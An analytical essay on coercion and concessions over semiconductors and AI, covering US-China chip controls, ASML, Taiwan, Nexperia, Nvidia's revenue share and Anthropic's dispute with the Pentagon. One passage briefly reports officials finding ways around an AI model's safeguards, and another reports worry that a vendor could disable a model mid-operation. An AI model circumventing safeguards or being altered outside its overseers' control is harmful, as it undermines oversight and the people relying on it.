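The sequence is evidence about yielding only where the American steps were concessions. Critics of the administration see a series of capitulations. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule fits that description best, because Washington imposed the rule, faced a severe threat and then suspended it. The H200 approval fits it poorly, because no threat was pending and Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chips, which it would not normally do if it had forced Washington to sell them.

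The truce was an uneven exchange, although each side suspended something it had recently imposed and both renewed their suspensions on similar terms. China kept the licensing system that had produced the magnet shortage. It had introduced that system in April in response to U.S. tariffs, which Washington then reduced. The Affiliates Rule, meanwhile, remains suspended.

A third explanation is that the administration wanted to sell chips anyway. Trump and several of his advisers accepted Nvidia's argument that sales keep China dependent on American technology, and the government would receive a share of the revenue. Dennis Wilder, the former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Trump "believes in tech exports to China". If this explanation is right, the H200 approval was not a concession to a threat and, strictly speaking, could not set a precedent for yielding, though Beijing might still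 mistake it for a concession. The H20 is harder to classify because Lutnick tied it to magnets. His statement does not prove that Washington would otherwise have refused, because a seller has good reason to present a sale he already wants to make as a favour and ask for something in return.

American policy may also look inconsistent because different people were making it. BIS issued the November rule but said in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Rhodium Group reports that the Commerce Department had delayed listing Megaspeed for months, despite pressure from Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others. Zhou said Beijing recognised that American agencies had "different practices".

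This explanation weakens the argument from reputation, because a concession by a divided government mainly shows which officials prevailed that month. The division also makes American promises less reliable. Bessent had negotiated the truce, so Beijing cannot assume that officials who negotiate a deal will oppose the next control.

The evidence favours a different explanation for each decision. The decision on the Affiliates Rule was a concession under threat. The H20 decision was part of an exchange that many in the administration wanted anyway, and the H200 decision looks mostly like commercial policy. After the one clear concession, on the Affiliates Rule, Beijing kept to most of the formal truce but was slow with its deliveries. It did not publicly demand the removal of another chip control in exchange for its minerals.

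### The missing comparison

Nobody knows whether Beijing would have asked for high-bandwidth memory if Washington had refused to release the H20. Suppose Beijing was 90% likely to ask after getting the H20 back, and would have been 70% likely to ask otherwise. The concession would then account for two out of every nine requests. If the 70% figure were 30% instead, it would account for six out of nine. Only one request has been reported, and it fits both pairs of figures equally well.

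The timing of the concessions also makes their effect hard to isolate. Washington gave way in 2025 when American factories were short of magnets, which was also when Beijing had the most reason to press for more. Tariffs, soybeans, aircraft and Taiwan were under discussion in the same months, so a change in Chinese behaviour could be a response to any of them.

Washington also refused some things in the same period, and these refusals are the closest available substitute for a comparison. It kept its controls on Blackwell chips when it allowed exports of the H200, and Beijing did not cut off minerals in response. This is only mild evidence against the fear that one concession makes the next refusal impossible, because Beijing may have tolerated the refusals to keep the other benefits it was getting from the truce.

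The January 2027 deadlines could provide slightly better evidence. If Washington lets the Affiliates Rule take effect on 10 January and Beijing then restores its minerals ban, both will have carried out the penalties built into the truce, and the episode will provide little evidence about whether yielding invites demands. If Washington renews its suspension and adds no new controls, but Beijing still threatens to restore the ban unless it gets memory or chipmaking tools, that will support Pericles's warning much more strongly than anything in the record so far.

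## When the coercer is a stronger partner or a much larger state

Most governments that receive a demand over chips have far less leverage than Washington or Beijing. The Netherlands and Taiwan rely on the United States for their security, and South Korea sent about a quarter of its exports to China when Beijing began to punish it in 2016.

### What a target's weakness changes

A concession damages a target's reputation for resolve only if the coercer learns something from it. Suppose a coercer is already 95% sure that a dependent target will yield. Seeing it yield can raise that estimate by at most five percentage points, compared with up to 50 if the coercer had thought the chances were even. A target known to be dependent therefore has less reputation to lose. It may still have some, because in the experiments by Renshon and colleagues, a record of backing down affected people's expectations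 just as much when the country was the weaker side.

A target's resolve also cannot deter a coercer that gains by carrying out its threat, and a stronger state may be able to impose the policy it asked for. Suppose the stronger state gains 10 if the target yields. If the target refuses, and the state would lose 5 by imposing the policy but secure 80% of the benefit, it still comes out ahead by 8 − 5 = 3. If the target found other suppliers, and the imposed policy then secured only 30% of the benefit, imposing it would leave the state 2 worse off. The target's resolve could then deter the state, but only because the target had an alternative.

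### The Netherlands and ASML's machines

ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which factories need to mass-produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government approved EUV exports to China in 2018. American officials lobbied against the decision, and the prime minister let the licence lapse in 2019 before ASML had shipped any EUV machines there, according to *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* (van der Lugt, 2024).

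Washington then turned to DUV machines. It argued that Chinese factories could use them to make advanced chips if they added certain other equipment, most of which, van der Lugt points out, was American. The Netherlands and Japan reached a deal with Washington in early 2023, but published so little about it that CSIS had to infer the terms in *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*. That March the Dutch government announced export licence requirements for the most advanced DUV machines. ASML said in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it did not expect them to have a material effect on the company.

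The Dutch government settled the details in June, and four months later Washington went further on its own. Washington had previously claimed jurisdiction over foreign machines with at least 25% American content. It cut that threshold to zero for older DUV models, then restricted them for a small number of advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Dutch government introduced its own licence requirement for the two models concerned. Because American rules defer to an ally's equivalent controls, ASML would now apply to the Dutch government instead of Washington (ASML, 2024). The Dutch had regained the right to decide on licences by adopting a restriction that Washington had already chosen. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, said the decision was "for our safety", while teiss' *Dutch government retakes export control over two ASML tools from US* described it as a way to relieve tension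 with Washington.

The next issue was servicing. In August 2024, *ASML faces more restrictions in China* (van Gerven, 2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Dutch would not renew some of ASML's licences to maintain its best DUV machines in China. Yet ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, written two years later, says ASML can still service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which American toolmakers may not do. If both accounts are right, the Dutch gave up less on servicing than the first report suggested.

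That gap is a main target of the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, a bill introduced in April 2026. It would give allies 150 days, with one possible 90-day extension, to match American restrictions on selling and servicing chipmaking tools. If an ally did not comply, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's machines. It could lift them once the ally had equivalent rules, but would have to reimpose them if the ally later weakened those rules. Officials would also review the list of restricted equipment every year, so a country that complied in full could face a longer list the next year.

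The Dutch government has resisted this bill more openly than any earlier demand. Its foreign ministry called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. If it passes, the Dutch plan both to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU (Ma 2026, *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*, citing Reuters).

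### Whether the Dutch concessions led to the later demands

Each American demand covered more machines than the last, as Pericles would have predicted, but a single aim, keeping China from making advanced chips, explains most of the sequence. Without EUV machines, China's best remaining route was DUV machines. When the newest of those were restricted too, older models and the machines already in Chinese factories became more important. If the Dutch had refused in 2019, Washington would presumably have kept asking about EUV. The concession changed what Washington asked for next, but it may not have made another demand more likely.

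Van der Lugt's account is less favourable to Washington. She said in IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* that the EUV agreement had included an understanding that DUV exports could continue, because those machines could not make the most advanced chips. If so, Washington broke an assurance, although one that depended on a technical judgment and might not hold if that judgment changed. The terms are not public, and van der Lugt had worked for a Dutch party that wanted the EU to respond.

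Events after October 2023 provide some evidence of a precedent effect. Washington had overridden a limit the Dutch had just set, and it faced almost no consequences. The Dutch parliament rejected a motion to invoke the EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument, and Liesje Schreinemacher, then the trade minister, said the American rules were not directed against the Netherlands. According to ChinaTalk, the Dutch and Japanese have also implicitly accepted American jurisdiction when Washington acts against smuggling of banned tools. Members of Congress could reasonably conclude that another such rule would meet little resistance.

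However, Congress presents the bill as a response to what allies have not conceded. American companies lost their servicing business in China and expected the Dutch and Japanese to lose theirs too. On that view, the allies provoked the new demand by complying only in part, and full compliance might have prevented this particular bill.

The word "coercion" fits some of these steps better than others. In 2019 the Americans appear to have relied mainly on persuasion, and the Dutch had their own security reasons to keep EUV machines out of China. The pressure was stronger in 2023, and Van der Lugt reports that Washington even brought its support for Ukraine into the negotiations. The October 2023 rule was closer to brute force because it left the Dutch no choice. The MATCH Act is coercion in the strict sense because it combines a demand with a deadline, a penalty and a way to avoid the penalty.

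ASML has alternatives to its Chinese customers, but not to its American technology. China provided 27% of its sales in 2025, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*, and ASML expects that share to fall to about 20% in 2026. Demand from AI companies has meanwhile brought it record revenue. ASML therefore loses less by yielding, but refusing is no easier, because to refuse effectively it would have to replace its American components, including the light sources that its subsidiary Cymer makes in California.

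### Taiwan's factories and Washington's tariffs

Taiwan negotiated over where its companies would build factories. In March 2025, after President Trump had threatened tariffs on Taiwanese chips, TSMC promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States. A month later Washington announced a 32% tariff on most other Taiwanese goods, and cut it to 20% in August. In September Lutnick, the commerce secretary, proposed that half of the chips Americans need should be made in the United States. Taiwan's vice-premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that her negotiators had never agreed to such a split and would not.

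Washington made a deal even though Taiwan had refused the equal split. In January 2026 it agreed to lower the tariff to 15%. In return, Taiwanese companies would invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government would guarantee another $250 billion in credit. Lutnick said the investment included TSMC's $100 billion, so Taiwan was able to offer part of an earlier concession a second time.

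The pressure continued after the deal. Lutnick told CNBC that the aim was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, and that companies that did not build there would probably face a 100% tariff. Cheng called the 40% target impossible. Whether this was a larger demand depends on how much of Taiwan's output Americans buy. If they bought 60% of it, the earlier target of making half of those chips in the United States would move 30% of Taiwan's production, so 40% would be a substantial increase. If they bought 80%, the two targets would be the same. In either case, Lutnick had wanted the factories before Taiwan conceded anything, so the new figure is hard to attribute to the deal.

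Taiwan might have gained by waiting. In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the 15% tariff did not authorise tariffs. But Washington bases its threat against chips on a different law, so the ruling did not remove that threat. Taiwan also had more at stake than trade, since it buys most of its weapons from the United States and hopes for American help if China attacks.

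That shared interest makes the investment partly a payment for security and partly ordinary business, since TSMC's largest customers are American. Many Taiwanese believe that Washington has a reason to defend the island because the world depends on its factories. If they are right, each factory that opens in Arizona weakens Taiwan's position in the next negotiation, which is the danger in Fearon's model. The size of the effect depends on how quickly TSMC moves its most advanced production, and so far the company has kept the newest generation in Taiwan.

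### Nexperia: a government caught between two coercers

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It sends most of them to a factory in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging. The United States put Wingtech on its Entity List in December 2024. According to documents a Dutch court later released, American officials told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape similar restrictions.

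Washington published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies such as Nexperia, on 29 September. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a 1952 law to take the power to block the company's decisions. Within days an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive. Karremans said he feared the company's technology and production would move to China, and denied acting under American pressure. CSIS considers that pressure part of the reason he acted.

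Beijing responded on 4 October by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. Carmakers soon ran short of chips, and Honda had to shut down production in Mexico. The dispute eased largely because of the truce between Washington and Beijing at the end of the month. Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule, and Beijing began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order as a gesture of goodwill. China's commerce ministry called this a first step and asked him to revoke the order completely.

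Both sides gave way on the measures that were hurting carmakers, but not on who should control Nexperia. Beijing resumed exports even though the court's suspension of the chief executive stayed in force and Wingtech's authority had not been restored. The Dutch minister gave up emergency powers that he had little further use for while the court's measures lasted. Beijing's request for full revocation came after this partial concession, but it repeated an original demand that the concession had not met.

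The dispute has since moved to the courts. Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026) reported that a Dongguan court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze would not affect its daily operations, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech replied that the order had no effect in China and promised to appeal, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). Wingtech brought the Chinese case and has a commercial reason to want Nexperia back, so the lawsuits are weak evidence that Beijing is asking for more.

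If American pressure did influence Karremans, the Netherlands suffered Chinese coercion partly because it had accommodated Washington. Beijing was defending a Chinese owner from a harmful measure and didn't need to infer anything about Dutch resolve. Models with one target and a series of challengers omit the danger that accommodating one state will provoke another, which is greatest for countries that depend on two rivals. CSIS warns that the MATCH Act could expose the Netherlands to this danger again, because Beijing might retaliate against Dutch industry for restrictions that Washington demanded.

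### South Korea and the Three Nos

South Korea had faced a similar problem a decade earlier. In July 2016 it agreed to host THAAD, an American missile defence system intended to protect it from North Korea. Beijing objected that the system's radar could reach deep into China and would weaken its nuclear deterrent. Reynolds and Goodman recount that, over the following months, Chinese officials restricted South Korean films and games, stopped group tours, and closed 87 of the 99 Chinese stores of Lotte, the company that had provided the land. The number of Chinese visitors fell by more than 60%.

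South Korea's economy was much smaller than China's, but China could not easily replace the components and materials that South Korea supplied to its factories. These made up about 70% of South Korea's exports to China, and Beijing left most of them alone. It also allowed Samsung to go ahead with a $7 billion investment in Xi'an. South Korean exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the dispute took only 0.4 percentage points off the country's growth.

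The two governments settled the dispute in October 2017. South Korea's foreign minister stated what became known as the Three Nos: no additional THAAD deployment, no participation in the American missile defence network, and no military alliance with the United States and Japan. South Korea also prepared to approve billions of dollars of new investment in China. The existing missile battery stayed in place. Tourists and trade returned, although Lotte never recovered and eventually closed its last Chinese store.

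In August 2022 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that South Korea had also declared "one restriction", meaning a limit on the use of the battery it already had. The South Korean government denied making any such commitment. President Yoon Suk Yeol had taken office that May after promising a harder line towards China, and described the Three Nos as "an explanation of our position", not a promise.

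Beijing had objected to the radar from the beginning, and Chinese media were already writing about a restriction on it in late 2017, so the added restriction probably did not grow out of the concession. Beijing's statement came when Seoul was about to put the battery into full operation, and that change of course is a likelier trigger than the earlier concession. The vague settlement helped both sides in 2017, since Seoul could say that it had given up nothing new and Beijing could say that it had won a promise. Five years later, however, they had no agreed text to settle what the promise had been.

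The Chinese measures in this case were plainly coercion, even though Beijing had a real security concern. The harm began after Seoul made a decision that Beijing opposed and ended when Seoul offered a political substitute. It is less certain that the Three Nos were much of a concession, because the South Korean government had no plans to do any of the three things.

### When pressure ended, and why

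Reynolds and Goodman found that China consistently ended its pressure when it received the concessions it wanted. Stimson Center's *Economic Coercion from the People's Republic of China* offers a reason. Beijing mostly uses economic pressure to punish governments for specific acts it objects to, such as receiving the Dalai Lama, and less often to make them do something new. Once a government backs down, Beijing has no immediate reason to continue. Whether another dispute follows depends largely on whether that government, or another, does something Beijing objects to.

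The Philippines is the clearest exception. In April 2012 Philippine and Chinese ships confronted each other at Scarborough Shoal, a disputed reef in the South China Sea, and China turned away shipments of Philippine bananas. The United States brokered a withdrawal in June. The Philippine ships left, the Chinese ships stayed, and from July they blockaded the shoal. A senior Chinese diplomat later claimed that there had never been a deal. The concession did strengthen the coercer, because whoever stayed controlled the shoal. But Beijing already wanted control of it before the confrontation, so the concession gave it an opportunity more than a new aim.

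Japan made one concession and refused the next. After Japan arrested a Chinese fishing captain in September 2010, Chinese customs stopped processing rare earth shipments to Japan. Tokyo released the captain, and Beijing then demanded an apology, which Japan never gave. Exports reportedly resumed within five days of the release. The demand for an apology looks like the escalation Pericles predicted, but Beijing was not willing to keep up the embargo to get it.

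Australia refused more completely. In 2020 China restricted imports of Australian barley, wine, coal and other goods after Australia called for an inquiry into the origins of Covid-19, and the Chinese embassy produced a list of 14 grievances. Exports of the targeted goods to China fell by about $4 billion, but the Australian treasury estimated that sales to new markets offset $3.3 billion of that. Australia did not reverse the policies on the list. China lifted its barley tariffs in August 2023 and its wine tariffs in March 2024. Australia had offered China something by then, since a new government had softened its tone and suspended its complaints at the World Trade Organization. Refusal worked, but some exporters waited more than three years for the restrictions to end.

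The cost to China's economy influenced what Beijing restricted and for how long. Beijing never limited imports of Australian iron ore, because Chinese steelmakers could not buy enough elsewhere, and it lifted restrictions on Canadian pork after a disease killed much of China's pig herd. Such restraint helps a target that sells something China needs. It offers less protection against a cut-off of rare earths, which costs China some export revenue but leaves its own factories supplied. These cases also do not show how many governments changed course before Beijing acted. The Stimson Center regards this chilling effect as easy to overlook because such decisions usually happen in private.

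European governments once made the United States back down by jointly refusing to comply with its sanctions. According to ChinaTalk, the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries in 1982 to stop work on a gas pipeline from the Soviet Union to Western Europe. Several European governments told companies on their territory to continue, and Washington withdrew the sanctions a few months later.

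The Dutch are now seeking similar support from Germany, France and the European Commission. They start from a weaker position, because the pipeline promised gas to much of Western Europe, whereas ASML's Chinese sales mainly benefit one company. When the Dutch asked for a European debate on the restrictions in 2022, other governments showed little interest, and France wanted export controls to remain a national matter. American chipmakers' dependence on ASML's machines may help the Dutch more, because a penalty severe enough to damage the company would soon hurt factories in the United States.

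## When a government coerces its own AI companies

An American company has even less leverage over Washington than the Dutch government has. Washington licenses the company's exports, buys its products and makes the laws it has to obey. But the company can sue, and a judge can order the government to stop. Two disputes from 2025 and 2026 show how much the ability to sue helps. Nvidia and its American competitor AMD appeared to accept a demand for a share of their revenue, while Anthropic rejected a demand from the Pentagon.

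### A 15% share of chip sales

In August 2025, a few weeks after Washington agreed to license Nvidia's H20 again, President Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from selling that chip and AMD's comparable MI308 in China.

William Reinsch raised two legal objections in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports "from the states", and the law that authorises export controls forbids charging a fee for a licence. The government could answer the first by pointing out that many of the chips go to China from Taiwan. It could also argue that the charge was on revenue, not exports, though Reinsch doubted that a court would agree. But it was unclear whether anyone besides Nvidia and AMD could sue, and both had reportedly agreed to pay. By yielding, a company may therefore give up the protection of the courts for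 others as well as itself.

The larger worry in Chatham House's *Trump's AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) was that Washington would start using licences as leverage over other companies. Policymakers in allied countries already feared Washington might press ASML to set up operations in the United States.

Nvidia may never have paid the 15%. News Made Clear's *Nvidia lawyer told Congress company would not pay 15% of H20 sales* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, told the heads of two House committees under oath in December 2026 that the administration had expressed an "intent or expectation" of receiving the money. He said he had replied that Nvidia would not pay, because no statute or regulation required it. His statement does not settle whether Nvidia eventually paid something, and he was not speaking for AMD. If his account is right, Nvidia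 refused in private while the public believed for 16 months that it had yielded, which would have misled any other company trying to judge what Washington could demand.

### From 15% to 25%

In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the more powerful H200 to China in return for 25% of the sales. Jensen Huang told the committees that Trump had asked for 50%, Huang had suggested 15%, and Trump had decided on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*).

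The increase from 15% to 25% in four months looks like the greater demand that Pericles predicted, but a better chip could also explain it, because a seller with a higher profit margin can afford to give up more. Whether it does depends on what Nvidia earns on each chip. Suppose the older chip costs 60 to supply for every 100 of revenue. The seller gains 40, and a 15% charge takes 37.5% of that gain. If the newer chip costs only 35 to supply, the seller gains 65, and taking the same share of the gain would require a charge of about 24%. If the margins were equal, however, a 25% charge would take 62.5% of the gain, and something else would have to explain the increase.

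Huang's counter-offer is better evidence of a precedent. He proposed the rate from August, so by December the two men were no longer bargaining over whether Nvidia should pay, only over how much. Huang also said that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government wanted 25% of sales of its newer Blackwell chips.

On the other hand, the H200 arrangement looks more like a trade than a concession to a threat. Washington had banned the H20 after Nvidia had been selling it legally, but under the existing limits it had never let Nvidia sell China a chip as powerful as the H200. Huang called the chance to compete in China "a big gift" and valued the market Nvidia had left behind at about $100 billion a year. A company's willingness to pay for a new opportunity shows how much it values that opportunity, but doesn't show how it would respond to a threat.

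The government also changed the legal form of its demand in January 2026, when it imposed a 25% tariff on chips that pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan to China. The tariff is also legally doubtful, but it let the government answer Teter's complaint that no rule existed. If officials had that complaint in mind, Nvidia's private refusal led them to make a better-prepared demand.

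The tariff cannot have raised much at first because, as Quaggin reported, hardly any H200s had reached China by July. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first limited deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August.

In December 2026 Trump said he had thought about having the government take a stake in Nvidia. White House officials reportedly considered the idea serious, although Trump had not yet raised it with the company. A stake would be a larger demand than any percentage of sales. But Trump made the remark when a scandal had weakened Huang and Congress was investigating Nvidia, so these troubles may explain it better than what the company conceded in 2025.

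### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over contract terms. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A few months later, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction on military use and accept "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept two, which prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

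On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. The first threat was coercion because it left the choice to Anthropic, while the second was closer to brute force.

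Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it. Formal designations followed under two different laws. Yet on 4 March, the day Anthropic received its notice, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said "we are very close here". The Pentagon was apparently still using the penalty to get an agreement.

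The Pentagon argued that a supplier with its own rules about lawful operations could make those operations fail. Michael wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a conflict. He also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He said Anthropic had proposed that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception to one of its limits.

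Anthropic replied that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI can do with Americans' data. The limits on these uses existed only in the contract. Once the Pentagon had installed a model, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, change it or shut it down. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the operation, and offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

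### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" term, so OpenAI's presumably does. The deal reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff.

If that description is right, OpenAI kept some protection while leaving the government free to decide which uses to allow. That freedom may have mattered more to Hegseth than the particular uses, since he had told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. OpenAI's terms were not necessarily safer for the military, because a technical safeguard might make a model stop working during an operation, depending on how it is built, which a contractual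 limit cannot do.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in California and in Washington, because Congress had assigned disputes under one of the two laws to the federal appeals court in Washington. The results differed:

| Measure against Anthropic | What the courts decided |
|---|---|
| Trump's order to all federal agencies | The California court blocked it in August 2026 |
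| Hegseth's ban on business with military contractors | The California court blocked it in August 2026 |
| Designation under a 2010 law on sabotage by an "adversary" | The California court set it aside in August 2026 |
| Designation under a 2018 law on manipulation by "any person" | The Washington court upheld it in September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger. Officials had also kept talking to the company about its newer model, Mythos. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that it could not impose penalties that went far beyond ending its own purchases.

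The Washington court ruled for the Pentagon two to one, for reasons described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority held that the 2018 law applies even to a company with "noble intentions" if it shapes a product in a way that could deny the military its use. Anthropic cannot access an installed model, but it trains every new version, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old ones. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions about AI.

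Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In November, Morse argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court probably would, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until a court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it.

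### What refusal cost

Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and harmed its reputation ahead of a planned share sale, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The company had reason to give a high figure in court. When the Washington court declined to suspend the designation in April, it described the financial risk as "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

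The Pentagon lost a supplier whose model Hegseth had praised for its "exquisite capabilities", but it replaced that supplier fairly quickly. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by September. Anthropic's refusal kept its model from uses the company objected to, but the military could still find another model for those uses.

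### Which company faced more demands afterwards

On 12 June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those it employs, from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company took the models offline while disputing the reasons for the order. The order came from the Commerce Department, and officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). That would have been a reason to act whatever Anthropic had told the Pentagon in February, so the order isn't clear evidence of further punishment.

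The same month, Trump signed a memo that bars AI suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on unless the government approves. Anthropic's refusal probably contributed to this demand, since the memo addresses the danger that Michael had described. But the memo also applies to suppliers that had never refused anything, so OpenAI's agreement in February did not spare it a new obligation in June. A company that had already accepted all lawful uses did, however, have less to lose from the memo.

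The government asked Nvidia for a larger share after the 15% deal, and may yet ask for a stake in the company. So a company that refused, one that agreed and one that apparently agreed in public but refused in private all faced further demands. The comparison is weak evidence about cause, because the government wanted different things from each company. It wanted money from Nvidia and could always ask for more. It wanted Anthropic to remove two clauses, after which there would be nothing left to remove.

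### Whether yielding would have invited more

That last point seems to count against the argument for refusing, since the Pentagon would have had no further limits to attack if Anthropic had dropped its two. But by permitting "all lawful uses", Anthropic would have conceded later demands in advance. If Congress, a court or the Pentagon's own lawyers later decided that some new form of surveillance was lawful, the contract would already cover it and the Pentagon would not have to ask. Anthropic's complaint that surveillance law has fallen behind AI makes this a practical concern.

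The earlier bargaining also gives some support to Pericles. Anthropic had worked with the Pentagon under agreed restrictions, then gave up most of them, and still received an ultimatum about the rest. But the Pentagon had asked it to drop all of them from the start, so the ultimatum repeated a demand that Anthropic had only partly met. It is evidence that a partial concession did not satisfy the government, but not that the concession made the government want more.

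Anthropic argues in its petition for a rehearing that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). If Anthropic is right, the Pentagon could use the same label to enforce any contract term it considers essential, including terms unrelated to AI safety.

### The case against resisting an elected government

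The case for yielding is stronger here than it is between states. Neither Beijing nor Washington owes the other obedience, but a company must obey the laws of the country it operates in. Voters can also remove the officials who make decisions about war, unlike Amodei. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

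This argument is also a reason to doubt that a company's reputation for resolve is worth protecting. If AI companies became so good at refusing that governments stopped making demands, they would be as hard to regulate as to coerce. A company that wanted to avoid safety testing would benefit just as much as one that wanted to avoid building a surveillance system.

Even Thayer accepts that a company may turn the government down as a customer, and Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may buy elsewhere. They disagree about a supplier that the military already relies on. Thayer thinks such a supplier exercises a veto if it keeps conditions that were in its contract from the beginning, while Anthropic thinks it is only keeping to its terms. The objection to resisting an elected government is strongest against a company that disobeys a lawful order, and Anthropic obeyed the one it received in June.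 The objection is weaker against a company that declines to sign a contract the government wants. It gives little support to Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with Anthropic, for which Lin found no legal authority.

### What courts change

A company that expects to win in court has less to fear from a threat, but it can still suffer losses before the court rules. Suppose a penalty would cost a company 100, and the company has an even chance of winning in court but would lose 40 before winning. Its expected loss from refusing is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70, so it would refuse any demand that would cost more than 70 to meet. Without courts, it would refuse only demands that would cost more than 100.

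The government can reduce this protection by using more than one law. If either of two laws is enough to impose the whole penalty, the company must win both cases to avoid it. With an independent 50% chance in each case, it wins both only a quarter of the time, and its expected loss rises to 85. Anthropic's position was somewhat better, because its victory in California removed the widest bans even though the narrower exclusion survived.

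A court case also sets a rule for later disputes. If a state refuses a demand from another state, others can only guess whether it would refuse again. If a company refuses its government's demand and wins in court, the ruling restrains the government from repeating the demand, and other companies can rely on it. Yielding then has a larger precedent effect than it would between states, because the government remains free to repeat a demand that a judge would have stopped. But if the company refuses and loses, every later threat of the same kind becomes more believable. The September ruling, if it stands, may bring more pressure on AI suppliers than a quiet concession by Anthropic would have.

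Teter's refusal had no such effect because he gave it in private. Nvidia may have saved money, but no judge decided whether the 15% charge was legal.

### Rivals, customers and examples

AI companies also differ from states because they compete to supply the government. A state can block what the coercer wants by refusing to share a machine nobody else makes, but an AI company usually cannot, because the government can go to a competitor. If three companies could do the same job, and each would independently refuse 80% of the time, all three would refuse only 51% of the time. One company's refusal therefore does little to discourage the demand. This makes the precedent effect smaller for any single company and larger for the first one to agree, since its agreement ends the others' bargaining power. Nvidia is better placed because the government has no comparable American supplier for most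 advanced chips.

The roles in the chain-store story are also reversed here, with the government as the chain because it deals with many companies in turn. It can accept a loss in punishing one company to keep others from refusing. Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example" of Anthropic, and their willingness to give up a model they admired made the example more convincing.

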